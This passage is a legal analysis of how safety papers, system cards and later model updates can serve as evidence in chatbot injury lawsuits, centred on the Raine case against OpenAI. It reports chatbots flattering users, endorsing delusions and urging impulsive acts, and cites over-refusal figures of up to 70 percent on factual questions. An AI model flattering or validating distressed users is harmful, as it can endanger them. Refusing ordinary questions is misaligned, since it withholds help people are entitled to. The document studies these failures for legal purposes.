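The family objected that the jury should not have heard that testimony. In *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* (1980), Justice McGee held for the Texas Supreme Court that it was properly admitted. He distinguished industry custom from the state of the art, which he defined as the scientific knowledge, economic feasibility and practicalities of implementation at the time of manufacture. He wrote that an alternative may already exist and still not be feasible because of the time needed to put it to use. He treated feasibility as a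 matter of degree, and added that evidence about the state of the art helps the jury decide whether the product was defective but is not a defence in itself.

A chatbot developer would quote the passage about time. Ten months may not be long enough to reproduce a university's result, adapt it to a much larger model and check for side effects.

The man's reply is in Justice Campbell's dissent, which took the state of the art to mean what the industry knew, regardless of what it chose to do. The boat's manufacturer had testified that he could have made a kill switch himself but hadn't thought of it, and that no safety engineer had ever examined his boats. Campbell concluded that dealers had no kill switches to sell only because manufacturers had not bothered to fit them. This argument is stronger against an AI developer than it was against Boatland, because Boatland was a retailer and did not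 design the boat. The university's paper was also public, whereas Horton had kept his invention secret.

McGee did not say how much time is enough, but OpenAI's record suggests that a determined company can move quickly. In its system card of August 7, 2025, OpenAI described emotional dependency and distress as particularly hard to measure and said it was still developing its tests. According to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model eight weeks later, on October 3, after working with more than 170 mental-health experts, and reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80 percent. However, the work had begun before August and might have taken much longer with the methods of 2024.

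Unlike Bailey's boat, a chatbot has no single date of sale. The August and October versions in the table were both called GPT-5, yet they behaved very differently with people in distress. A court could ask what was feasible when the company launched the chatbot, when it launched the named model, or when it introduced the version the injured person was using. The last date makes the most sense because the company runs the model on its own computers and can change it after launch, while a boat maker cannot redesign a boat it has already sold. A paper that appeared after the named model's launch could then still help a plaintiff if the company had enough time to act on it before the injury. The company would object that it cannot rebuild its product every time a paper appears, and a court would have to allow it time for testing.

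European Union law is clearer on this point. Under the 2024 Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that keeps control of its software after release remains responsible for defects that arise while it has that control, including those caused by the lack of a necessary safety update.

Frequent updates also make the evidence harder to interpret. OpenAI notes that its scores for models already in use come from their latest versions. The 73.5 percent that the Raines cite for longer exchanges therefore describes GPT-4o as of around August 2025, and the version Adam used that April may have done better or worse. The tests change too. OpenAI first gave the August version of GPT-5 a score of 0.507 on emotional reliance and warned that the test was new and might change. In the system card for GPT-5.1, the same version scored 0.688.

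### Whether it would have saved this person

Even if the method was ready in time, an injured person must prove that its absence caused the injury. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, thinks this requirement will defeat many negligence claims, an argument that Ramakrishnan sets out. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a safety test, and its chatbot later gives someone dangerous advice. The injured person must show that the test would have led the company to hold the model back or add a safeguard, and that this would have prevented the harm. Weil expects this to be hard to prove because nobody can trace the cause of a particular reply through the model's inner workings.

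A plaintiff with a safety paper is in a stronger position than the plaintiff in Weil's example because he can name the missing safeguard. Without looking inside the model, his expert could feed it his recorded messages many times, with and without the safeguard, and count how often the replies changed. The experiment would still not settle what the plaintiff would have done. He would have answered different replies differently, and after a few exchanges the conversation would no longer have matched the recorded one.

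OpenAI's answer in the Raine case focuses on human causes of Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the family quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, though the family later chose to keep only part of them private.

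OpenAI also lists "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes of the death, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. This is the weakest part of its answer, because OpenAI describes its safety measurements for suicide and self-harm as longstanding, and a company that routinely tests for suicidal conversations can hardly call one unforeseeable.

Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts often relax the rules on causation when they would otherwise shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. If a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, the injured person can rarely prove that he would have obeyed a warning, so some courts presume that he would have. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors at a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that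 if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. That inference could allow the man in the example to prove causation even if the published method would have prevented only half of such injuries.

California's supreme court went further in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and son had drowned in a hotel pool with no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. The court made the hotel prove that its negligence had not caused the deaths.

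These cases may help chatbot plaintiffs less than Ramakrishnan suggests. It is hard to presume that someone would have heeded a warning if he had already received a hundred suggestions to seek help. The Raines can answer that the same chatbot was undermining those suggestions, and that their proposed alternative, ending the conversation, would not have depended on Adam taking advice. In *Haft*, the hotel's failure to provide a lifeguard also deprived the family of a witness. A chatbot company usually has a complete record of the conversation, so a judge has less reason to shift the burden of proof to the company.

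Ramakrishnan also acknowledges that judges are most lenient about causation when the evidence of negligence is strong. A single recent paper about a small model is fairly weak evidence of negligence, so if the man has nothing else, he can't expect much leniency on causation.

### A passed test as a defence

OpenAI also uses its own publications to defend itself. In its November 25, 2025 answer to the Raines, quoted by Ramakrishnan, the company says it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health". It says GPT-4o passed, "as shown by the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases". Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He thinks that argument would invite punitive damages, since the company would be admitting that it released a model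 whose dangers it could not control. In every case the developer instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

A passed test is evidence of care because it shows that the company looked for a danger before release. It helps the company most against a negligence claim, since strict liability does not depend on how careful the company was.

The value of a research result also depends on whether the test behind it could have found the danger. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without testing for emotional reliance or for mental-health crises other than suicide and self-harm, so it had not measured how the model handled delusions. OpenAI later wrote these tests and reported that the August version scored 0.507 on emotional reliance and 0.273 on mental health. The company warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic, so the second score does not mean that nearly three-quarters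 of ordinary replies were unsafe.

A high score can also mean that the test was too easy. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard set of prohibited requests, and that the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. The test may have looked adequate when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the jury would have to decide what a careful developer would have known then. If researchers had published evidence before that release that safeguards weaken in long conversations, the Raines could use it to argue that testing only single questions was careless, even if the research offered no remedy.

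The defence weakens as testing improves. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, it began using simulated users to test how its models handle extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A developer that still tested only single questions today would struggle to argue that its testing was state of the art.

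## How papers and system cards reach a jury

A judge has to admit a safety paper as evidence before a jury can weigh it. Federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence, and California's state courts apply the state's Evidence Code. The coordinated ChatGPT cases are in a state court in San Francisco, so the Evidence Code governs them. The federal and California rules can lead to opposite rulings on whether to admit evidence of later safety fixes.

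Evidence must be relevant, which means it must make a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. A paper on a safer training method will usually pass that test, but an alternative design can fail it. In December 2008, Kurt West's helicopter lost engine power over New Hampshire, and he was injured in the emergency landing. His experts wanted to testify that a revised engine-control system, available but not installed in his helicopter, would have prevented the crash. In *West v. Bell Helicopter Textron, Inc.* (2013), a federal judge excluded that opinion because the revision would at best have warned West of the fault, and the judge saw no reason to believe that a warning would have helped him. If the man in the example proposes only a better warning, he can expect the same objection.

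### The company's own words

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Judges generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made it. The university's paper would be hearsay if the man simply handed it to jurors to prove that the method halves dangerous replies.

He can use the company's own documents much more easily. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it. This covers system cards, safety frameworks, company blog posts, and what employees wrote about their work while employed there. California has a similar rule for statements a company authorised. The hearsay rule therefore shouldn't stop the Raines from using the GPT-5 system card to prove that GPT-4o scored 73.5 percent in longer exchanges.

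The company cannot use this rule to introduce its own documents. If OpenAI offers its scorecard to prove that GPT-4o passed its mental-health tests, the scorecard is hearsay. OpenAI would have to rely on another exception, such as the one for routine business records, or call the people who ran the tests. If those people testified, the Raines' lawyers could ask them why they had tested single questions.

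California is stricter about employees' statements. Section 1222 of its Evidence Code applies only if the company authorised the person to speak for it on the subject, and courts usually look for someone senior. A paper that the company approved for publication probably qualifies. A junior researcher's worried message to a colleague might not, though the plaintiff could still use it to show that the colleague had received a warning.

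### A paper as a warning

The man can also offer the university's paper solely to prove that the company had notice of the danger. The paper is not hearsay when used this way, because it can show that the company was warned even if its claims are wrong. He would need evidence that somebody at the company had read it, such as an email or a citation in the company's own research, or an argument that any competent developer would have read it. The judge would tell jurors not to treat the paper as proof that the method worked, so it would help him prove the company's knowledge but would hardly help him prove feasibility.

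A document's publication date also matters. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes a Mississippi case in which the plaintiff relied on a 1975 engineering standard. The court held that the standard could not, by itself, prove what the industry widely knew in 1974.

### Experts and preprints

The man needs an expert to prove that the method works. Rule 803(18), the exception for learned treatises, lets a lawyer read passages from a publication to the jury as evidence that they are true. An expert must have relied on the publication or been questioned about it on cross-examination, and an expert or the judge must recognise it as a reliable authority. Jurors hear the passages but don't receive the paper as an exhibit. A ten-month-old paper from a single group may be hard to establish as an authority, and a review of many studies would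 have a better chance.

California's hearsay exception for scientific books covers only facts of general notoriety, so it does not cover a paper's results on a new training method. But section 721 of the Evidence Code lets a lawyer cross-examine the other side's expert about a publication if that expert considered it or if an expert has established that it is reliable. In either case, the man's lawyers could read the paper's results to the company's expert and ask why those results were wrong.

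To admit the expert's own opinion under Rule 702, the judge must find it more likely than not that the opinion rests on enough facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested asking whether the theory has been tested, peer reviewed and published, how often the method errs, and whether the field accepts it.

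Much AI safety research first appears as a preprint, a paper posted before journal or conference review. That does not rule it out, because the Court in *Daubert* said that publication is not essential, and under Rule 703 an expert may rely on inadmissible material if experts in the field reasonably rely on that kind of material. Machine-learning researchers routinely rely on preprints. However, the expert can't use Rule 703 simply to read the preprint aloud to the jury. The side calling the expert may disclose otherwise inadmissible material only if its value in helping jurors assess the opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice.

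The gap between the experiment and the product is likely to be a bigger obstacle to admitting the research than the lack of peer review. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician's experts blamed his lung cancer partly on chemicals called PCBs, citing studies in which infant mice developed cancer after massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the opinions because the studies were too far removed from the electrician's exposure. A judge could likewise exclude an opinion based on a small model's answers to short test questions, unless the plaintiff's expert has repeated the experiment on a larger model.

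Some judges have been more lenient. In *West*, the judge provisionally let a surgeon testify about how quickly a bowel condition normally worsens. The surgeon had seen roughly nine patients with it and mentioned two articles that West's lawyers never gave the court. The judge reasoned that a weak factual basis normally affects how much weight an opinion deserves, not whether jurors may hear it. When Rule 702 changed in December 2023, the committee responsible wrote that many courts had misapplied it in this way, so a chatbot plaintiff should not count on such leniency.

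In California, *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) requires judges to exclude speculative expert opinions. Under *People v. Sanchez* (2016), an expert may repeat general background knowledge from hearsay sources but may not present hearsay about the particular facts of the case as true. A university's findings about chatbots in general look like background. An outside group's test of the chatbot the man used is closer to a particular fact, so his lawyers may need to call someone who ran the test.

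### Standards and safety frameworks

Hurwitz and Lu collected 107 reported cases that discuss industry standards. Complying with a standard almost never settled a case, and failing to comply rarely did so on its own. The sample is small, ChatGPT drafted much of the analysis for Hurwitz and Lu to revise, and some of the citations conflict. The article is therefore more reliable on the kinds of argument courts hear than on how often each one succeeds.

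Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already have legal force because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice. Their main example is the risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Its legal force is weak, since a jury may consider the framework but nobody is negligent merely for departing from it. Hurwitz and Lu add that courts respect industry custom largely because it reflects long experience, which AI developers have had little time to accumulate. A framework for identifying and documenting risks also gives little guidance on how a chatbot should answer a suicidal user.

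A developer's safety framework works in much the same way. If the company skipped a test it had promised to run, the man can present that as evidence of carelessness. But the promise does not automatically create a legal duty to him. He would usually also have to show that somebody relied on it or that the company's conduct increased the danger.

States differ most on strict liability. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), Pennsylvania's supreme court excluded evidence that a product complied with industry standards, because it shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct. California allows more evidence of industry practice. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a driver argued that his pickup truck should have had electronic stability control as standard equipment. The state's supreme court held that industry custom can be relevant to whether a safer design was feasible and what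 it would cost, but that a manufacturer cannot use custom to show that it behaved reasonably. A chatbot company in California could therefore cite its rivals' practice to argue that a crisis filter makes a chatbot less useful, but not to argue that the company was as careful as its rivals.

Standards that appear after a product's release can still help a plaintiff. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let an expert use a later standard to show that an alternative design was feasible, though not to show what manufacturers knew earlier.

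### Fixes made after the injury

Jurors may take a later fix as an admission that the old design was bad. If the fix would have made an earlier injury less likely, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the plaintiff from using it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging people from making things safer.

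The plaintiff can still use evidence of the fix for other purposes, including to contradict a witness or to prove that the precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. A defendant can prevent the second use by conceding feasibility. In *Espeaignnette v. Tierney*, the trial judge excluded evidence of a later modification on condition that the company not dispute at trial that the modification was feasible.

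By making that concession, a chatbot company would give up the argument that it had no time to adapt the published method, but it could still make the argument about over-refusal. In *Gauthier v. AMF* (1986), a case about a snow thrower, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a manufacturer does not dispute feasibility merely by arguing that a safety device's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

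Rule 407 does not cover changes made before the injury, even if they came after the product was designed or manufactured, according to the drafting committee's 1997 note in the U.S. Code (2010). The rule can therefore prevent one plaintiff from using an update as evidence when another plaintiff can use it. OpenAI's update of October 3, 2025 came after Lines's suicide attempt and Winters's blood clots, but Rule 407 would not stop someone whom ChatGPT harmed that November from using it. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in late April 2025, after Adam Raine's death but months before Winters's blood clots.

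Courts disagree about whether Rule 407 excludes evidence of a product change that the plaintiff's injury did not prompt. McQuillan (2023), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, compares two cases about medical products. Denise Chlopek lost most of a toe after wearing a cooling device continuously, and the manufacturer later changed the label to warn against doing so. The Seventh Circuit excluded the new label and called the company's motive for changing it irrelevant. In a case about hernia mesh, a federal judge in Ohio required some causal connection between the injury and the later measure. Otherwise, he reasoned, Rule 407 could cover a change made ten years afterwards. McQuillan prefers the Ohio approach. The Seventh Circuit's approach would be much better for a developer that updates its chatbot every few weeks, usually without having heard of the particular plaintiff.

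Most courts also decline to apply Rule 407 to changes made by third parties, since excluding a rival's improvement doesn't encourage the defendant to make its own. According to LexPlug's summary of *Raymond v. Raymond Corp*, the First Circuit held that Rule 407 did not cover the manufacturer's changes before the accident or another party's repairs after it. But the court let the trial judge exclude both under Rule 403, which applies when the danger of misleading or prejudicing jurors substantially outweighs the evidence's value. A crisis filter that a competitor introduced a month after the man's injury could be excluded on the same ground.

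### California's different rule

Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code also bars the use of later precautions to prove negligence or culpable conduct, but it does not mention product defects. Darrell Ault was injured in a vehicle with an aluminium part that he said was unsuitable. According to Quimbee's *Ault v. International Harvester Co*, the manufacturer switched the part to malleable iron after the accident. The jury heard about the change and found for Ault.

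In 1974 the Supreme Court of California upheld the use of that evidence, holding that section 1151 does not apply to strict liability. According to the evidence treatise *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, the court reasoned that a large manufacturer would make the repair anyway to protect its public image and avoid future lawsuits. That seems true of a company with hundreds of millions of users, but less obviously true of a small developer with one injured customer.

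Other states are divided over *Ault*. Around 2000, the law review article *Forma Scientific v. BioSera* counted sixteen state courts that admitted evidence of later repairs and eight that excluded it. Minnesota excludes it in design cases, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules*. Federal courts normally apply Rule 407 even when state law governs the rest of the claim, but the Tenth Circuit has refused to do so in product cases, according to Stephenson's *Alone and Out of Excuses*. Whether the jury learns of a fix can therefore depend on where the plaintiff sues.

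*Ault* makes the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product more important in the San Francisco cases. If it is a product, Lines can offer the October 2025 update as evidence that the March version was defective. If it is a service, he can claim only negligence, and section 1151 bars that use of the update. If both claims go to trial, the judge would have to give jurors the difficult instruction to consider the update on one claim and ignore it on the other.

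### Studies made after the injury

On April 19, 1979, a helicopter carrying logs crashed in Montana, killing both pilots. The owner blamed metal fatigue in a part connecting the mast to the rotor blades, while the manufacturer, Bell, blamed a reckless pilot and an overweight log. Bell ran a stress test after the crash. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters, Inc. v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), the Tenth Circuit approved admitting the results with any mention of a later redesign removed. Rule 407 protects steps that would have prevented the accident, not tests to find its cause.

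Goldberg Segalla (2021), a defence law firm writing about road accidents, treats firing or retraining a driver as an easy case for exclusion, but says that investigation reports and internal memoranda are not. A memo ordering employees to change a practice can itself be a remedial measure, whatever it is called. Some states exclude more evidence. Massachusetts also excludes the results of a defendant's investigation into an accident, according to the state's guide to evidence.

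Suppose that after the man's injury the company publishes a paper reporting that its chatbot endorsed delusions in 30 percent of long conversations and that a new training method, now in use, cut the rate to 10 percent. In most federal courts, jurors could hear the first number but might never hear the second unless the company disputed feasibility. The company's study would therefore give the man some of his best evidence, which he would not have if the company had fixed the fault without studying it. GPT-4o's score of 73.5 percent is a real example of the first kind of number, because it is a later measurement of the old model and not a repair.

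The man could also argue that testing a remedy without adopting it is not a remedial measure, because Rule 407 refers to measures that someone has taken. If a court agreed, a company that published a successful experiment but left its chatbot unchanged would have less protection than one that adopted the remedy.

### Research the company never published

In discovery, the man can demand internal test results, drafts of papers, messages among researchers, and records of safeguards the company considered and rejected. He can also question the researchers under oath. Federal courts allow discovery of any relevant, nonprivileged material that is proportional to the needs of the case, and California's rule is similarly broad. If the company says the material contains trade secrets, a judge can restrict who sees it.

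Companies have tried to withhold such material under a "self-critical analysis" privilege, arguing that people will not examine their own mistakes honestly if opponents can read the results. The idea began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a case about a hospital's staff meetings. Most states protect medical peer review by statute, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1995), but courts have mostly refused to extend the privilege to ordinary corporate safety work.

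In 1988, a cruise ship's first mate slipped on deck, hurt his back, and blamed oil from a leaking mooring device. He asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee, but the company released only heavily redacted extracts. The trial court upheld its claim of privilege, and the jury found against him. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial and held that no such privilege protects voluntary, routine safety reviews conducted before an accident. It reasoned that companies will keep conducting these reviews to avoid lawsuits and protect their reputations. It also warned that a privilege for manufacturers' safety reviews would make it nearly impossible to prove the malice required for punitive damages.

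A developer's regular safety tests look much like those reviews. The Ninth Circuit was more sympathetic to protecting investigations after an accident, because fear of disclosure is more likely to stifle a candid account of the accident's causes. But it did not have to decide that question. Some federal trial courts still consider the privilege case by case, using a four-part test that *Block Island Fishing Inc* (2018) sets out. California's courts cannot create new privileges, and a state appeals court rejected this one in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996).

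A company can get more protection by asking its lawyers to direct an investigation. Communications with lawyers for legal advice are privileged, and a separate rule protects material prepared mainly because of expected litigation, according to a National Law Review article on accident investigations. Neither rule protects tests that the company routinely runs on every model. The protection also depends on secrecy, so a company that wants to publish its findings can't expect to keep them out of court.

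| Document | What it can prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own paper or system card, offered by the plaintiff | Knowledge of the danger; measured failure rates | May postdate the injury or concern another version |
| The same document, offered by the developer | Care taken in testing | Hearsay, unless an exception applies |
| University paper or preprint | Notice; with an expert, feasibility | Gap between the model tested and the product |
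| Rival's system card or safeguard | That others found a safer design practicable | Hearsay if offered for its test results; error rates often unknown |
| Voluntary standard or safety framework | What a careful developer might do | Often too general; some states exclude compliance evidence in strict liability |
| Fix made after the injury | Feasibility, if disputed; in California, also a defect under strict liability | Rule 407 or section 1151 |
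| Study made after the injury | How dangerous the old version was | Judge may remove any mention of the fix; some states exclude the findings |
| Unpublished internal research | Knowledge; safeguards considered and rejected | Obtaining it in discovery; lawyers' privileges |

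## A worked example: flattery, distress and the cost of safeguards

Research on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them, is the nearest real counterpart to the paper in the hypothetical case. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, two groups had measured the problem and begun to test remedies. Developers have since replaced every model in those studies several times, so the studies are dated as computer science. They still matter in court because they were part of the state of the art when GPT-4o went on sale.

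### What researchers knew before GPT-4o

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (August 2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models, the largest nearly seventy times the size of the smallest. They asked each model for its opinion on subjects such as politics and philosophy after an imaginary user had stated a view. Training the smallest model to follow instructions made it repeat the user's view 26 percent more often, and bigger models generally did so more than smaller ones. All but the smallest model almost always rejected a false sum such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user offered no opinion, but tended to agree with it when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who believed it.

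The remedy was a short extra round of training on computer-generated examples. Each example paired a claim the model could already judge correctly with an invented user who agreed or disagreed with it, to teach the model that the user's opinion does not change the correct answer. Training took twenty minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. Afterwards the models repeated users' opinions 4.7 to 10 percent less often, and all but the smallest rejected the false sums almost every time, whatever the user believed. Their scores on two standard tests of general ability did not fall.

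This precaution costs so little that OpenAI would have to dispute its benefit, and it could cite several weaknesses in the paper. Wei and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions in a single format. Their smallest model got worse after retraining and agreed with every false sum. They did not check whether the retrained models would still agree with true sums, so the retraining may have worked partly by making the models more likely to disagree with any statement. They also mention in a footnote that ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard had shown no significant sycophancy in preliminary experiments.

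That footnote lost most of its value two months later. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found sycophancy in all of them. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that makes the chatbot Claude. The chatbots praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and repeated users' mistakes about who had written a famous poem. When the researchers replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots often abandoned it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent, though GPT-4 was affected least.

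Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause. In 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data, agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people had chosen. Anthropic had used choices like these to build a scoring model for training Claude 2. That model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the user's mistake above a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time.

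By May 2024, OpenAI had good reason to know that training a chatbot to win approval can teach it to flatter. A plaintiff would find it much harder to prove that a fix existed, because neither study tested whether less sycophantic training would stop a model from endorsing a delusion or a suicide plan.

Later research gives OpenAI more grounds for doubting that the 2023 remedy would have carried over. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations. The answers looked very similar, but the researchers could use the model's internal activity to tell the three kinds apart perfectly. Training that suppresses one kind may therefore leave another in place. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five ways researchers measure sycophancy and found that current research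 does not evaluate how people perceive the answers.

The problem has also persisted. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (October 2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues reported on 13 versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent after the first stage but present in every version that had gone through later stages. A developer can argue from this that nobody has a complete cure, but a plaintiff needs only a design that reduces the danger. The plaintiff can also answer that the fault arises at the stage where the developer decides how its chatbot should behave, which makes it easier to call a design choice.

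### The update OpenAI withdrew

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had described much the same risk eighteen months earlier.

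OpenAI's account of its own review would be relevant to a jury deciding whether the company had been careless. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" but had no test for it in its release process. Some of its expert testers said the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard tests looked good and the few users who had tried it liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec already had an entire section saying the model shouldn't be sycophantic. That section shows that OpenAI had recognised the danger, but it does not prove that the company had a method for preventing it.

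The withdrawal of the update is better evidence of feasibility. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night after the release, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company could therefore replace a model quickly even with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, the figure given in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Someone harmed while the update was live could name the previous version as the safer design.

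The withdrawal helps the Raines' case much less. OpenAI restored the version it had been running before April 24, which was probably the one Adam was using when he died earlier that month. His parents say that version was itself defective, so they need an alternative that was safer than it.

OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a launch over such problems even when users liked the new model. A person harmed by a later model could ask in discovery whether OpenAI kept that promise.

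### Published results for people in distress

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested except OpenAI's o3, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the models that tended to agree with apparently delusional users, especially in longer conversations.

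Someone harmed by GPT-4o that summer could therefore point to o3, which OpenAI was already running in ChatGPT, as a feasible safer design. OpenAI would answer that o3 reasons before it replies, which takes more time and computing. It could also cite its own warning that the tests did not allow exact comparisons between the companies' models or show how often the models misbehave in real use (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies had also relaxed some external safeguards for the tests.

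OpenAI measured over-refusal in its half of the exercise. On difficult factual questions, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but made more things up. The results show the trade-off between refusing and making mistakes, although the questions were not about distress.

The October 2025 update to GPT-5 is the best-documented safeguard for people in distress. Most of OpenAI's figures for it compare one version of GPT-5 with another, but its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also compares the update with GPT-4o, the model in the suits by the Raines, Lines and Winters. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found that the updated model gave 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o about suicide and self-harm, 42 percent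 fewer about emotional reliance, and 39 percent fewer about severe mental-health symptoms such as psychosis.

These results show a smaller improvement than OpenAI's automated scores, on which failures in conversations about severe mental-health symptoms fell by almost 90 percent between the previous GPT-5 and the update. The two measurements do not contradict each other, because they start from different models, but an expert comparing the update with GPT-4o should use the clinicians' figure. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, and OpenAI could argue that if professionals disagree about roughly one answer in four, no single design is plainly right.

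The update had few measured drawbacks. OpenAI reported that accuracy on a set of short factual questions fell from 46 to 44 percent, while the rate of invented answers rose from 49 to 52 percent. It did not report how often the new version wrongly treated someone as being in crisis, though it acknowledged that any system for detecting such rare conversations will raise false alarms.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 1,500 people in every million. A hypothetical detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would find 1,350 people at risk and flag almost 10,000 who are not, so about seven in eight of its alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if the chatbot responds by displaying a helpline number. If the chatbot ends the conversation, as the Raines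 propose, the false alarms become a serious problem.

In December 2025, Anthropic described the safeguard it had chosen, a small model that scans conversations on Claude for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with crisis services. It also published scores for Claude itself, tested without its usual standing instructions. The table compares an older model with two newer ones.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
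|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reply to a single message showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 0% | 0.075% | 0.075% |
| Appropriate behaviour over a longer conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Appropriate reply after an older model had mishandled the conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The old model looks almost as safe as the new ones on single messages, but in longer conversations it failed 44 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for Opus 4.5. Lawyers for the man in the hypothetical would want to use the longer tests, and could point out that a rival achieved the lower failure rate while refusing fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests.

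Anthropic's results on sycophancy show a harder trade-off. In simulated conversations, its newer models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. But when Anthropic gave them older conversations that might already have turned sycophantic, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10 percent of the time. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did so 37 percent of the time because Anthropic had trained it to push back more, which users could find excessive. A company defending a warm and agreeable chatbot could cite this as evidence that reducing sycophancy takes away something users value.

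### What developers added in 2026

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines real conversations rather than invented test messages. The company found about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted advice about their own lives, and an automated grader judged 9 percent of Claude's responses sycophantic. The rate was 25 percent for relationships and 38 percent for spirituality. The rate of sycophancy doubled from 9 to 18 percent when users pushed back.

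Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which users objected or gave one-sided accounts, and trained its next models on them. On relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Wei and colleagues had also used artificial examples, so a plaintiff could argue that their basic idea worked in a commercial product. If the case concerned a model released in 2024, the defence could reply that this evidence came nearly two years too late. Anthropic says it cannot attribute the improvement to the new data, because so much else changed between the two models.

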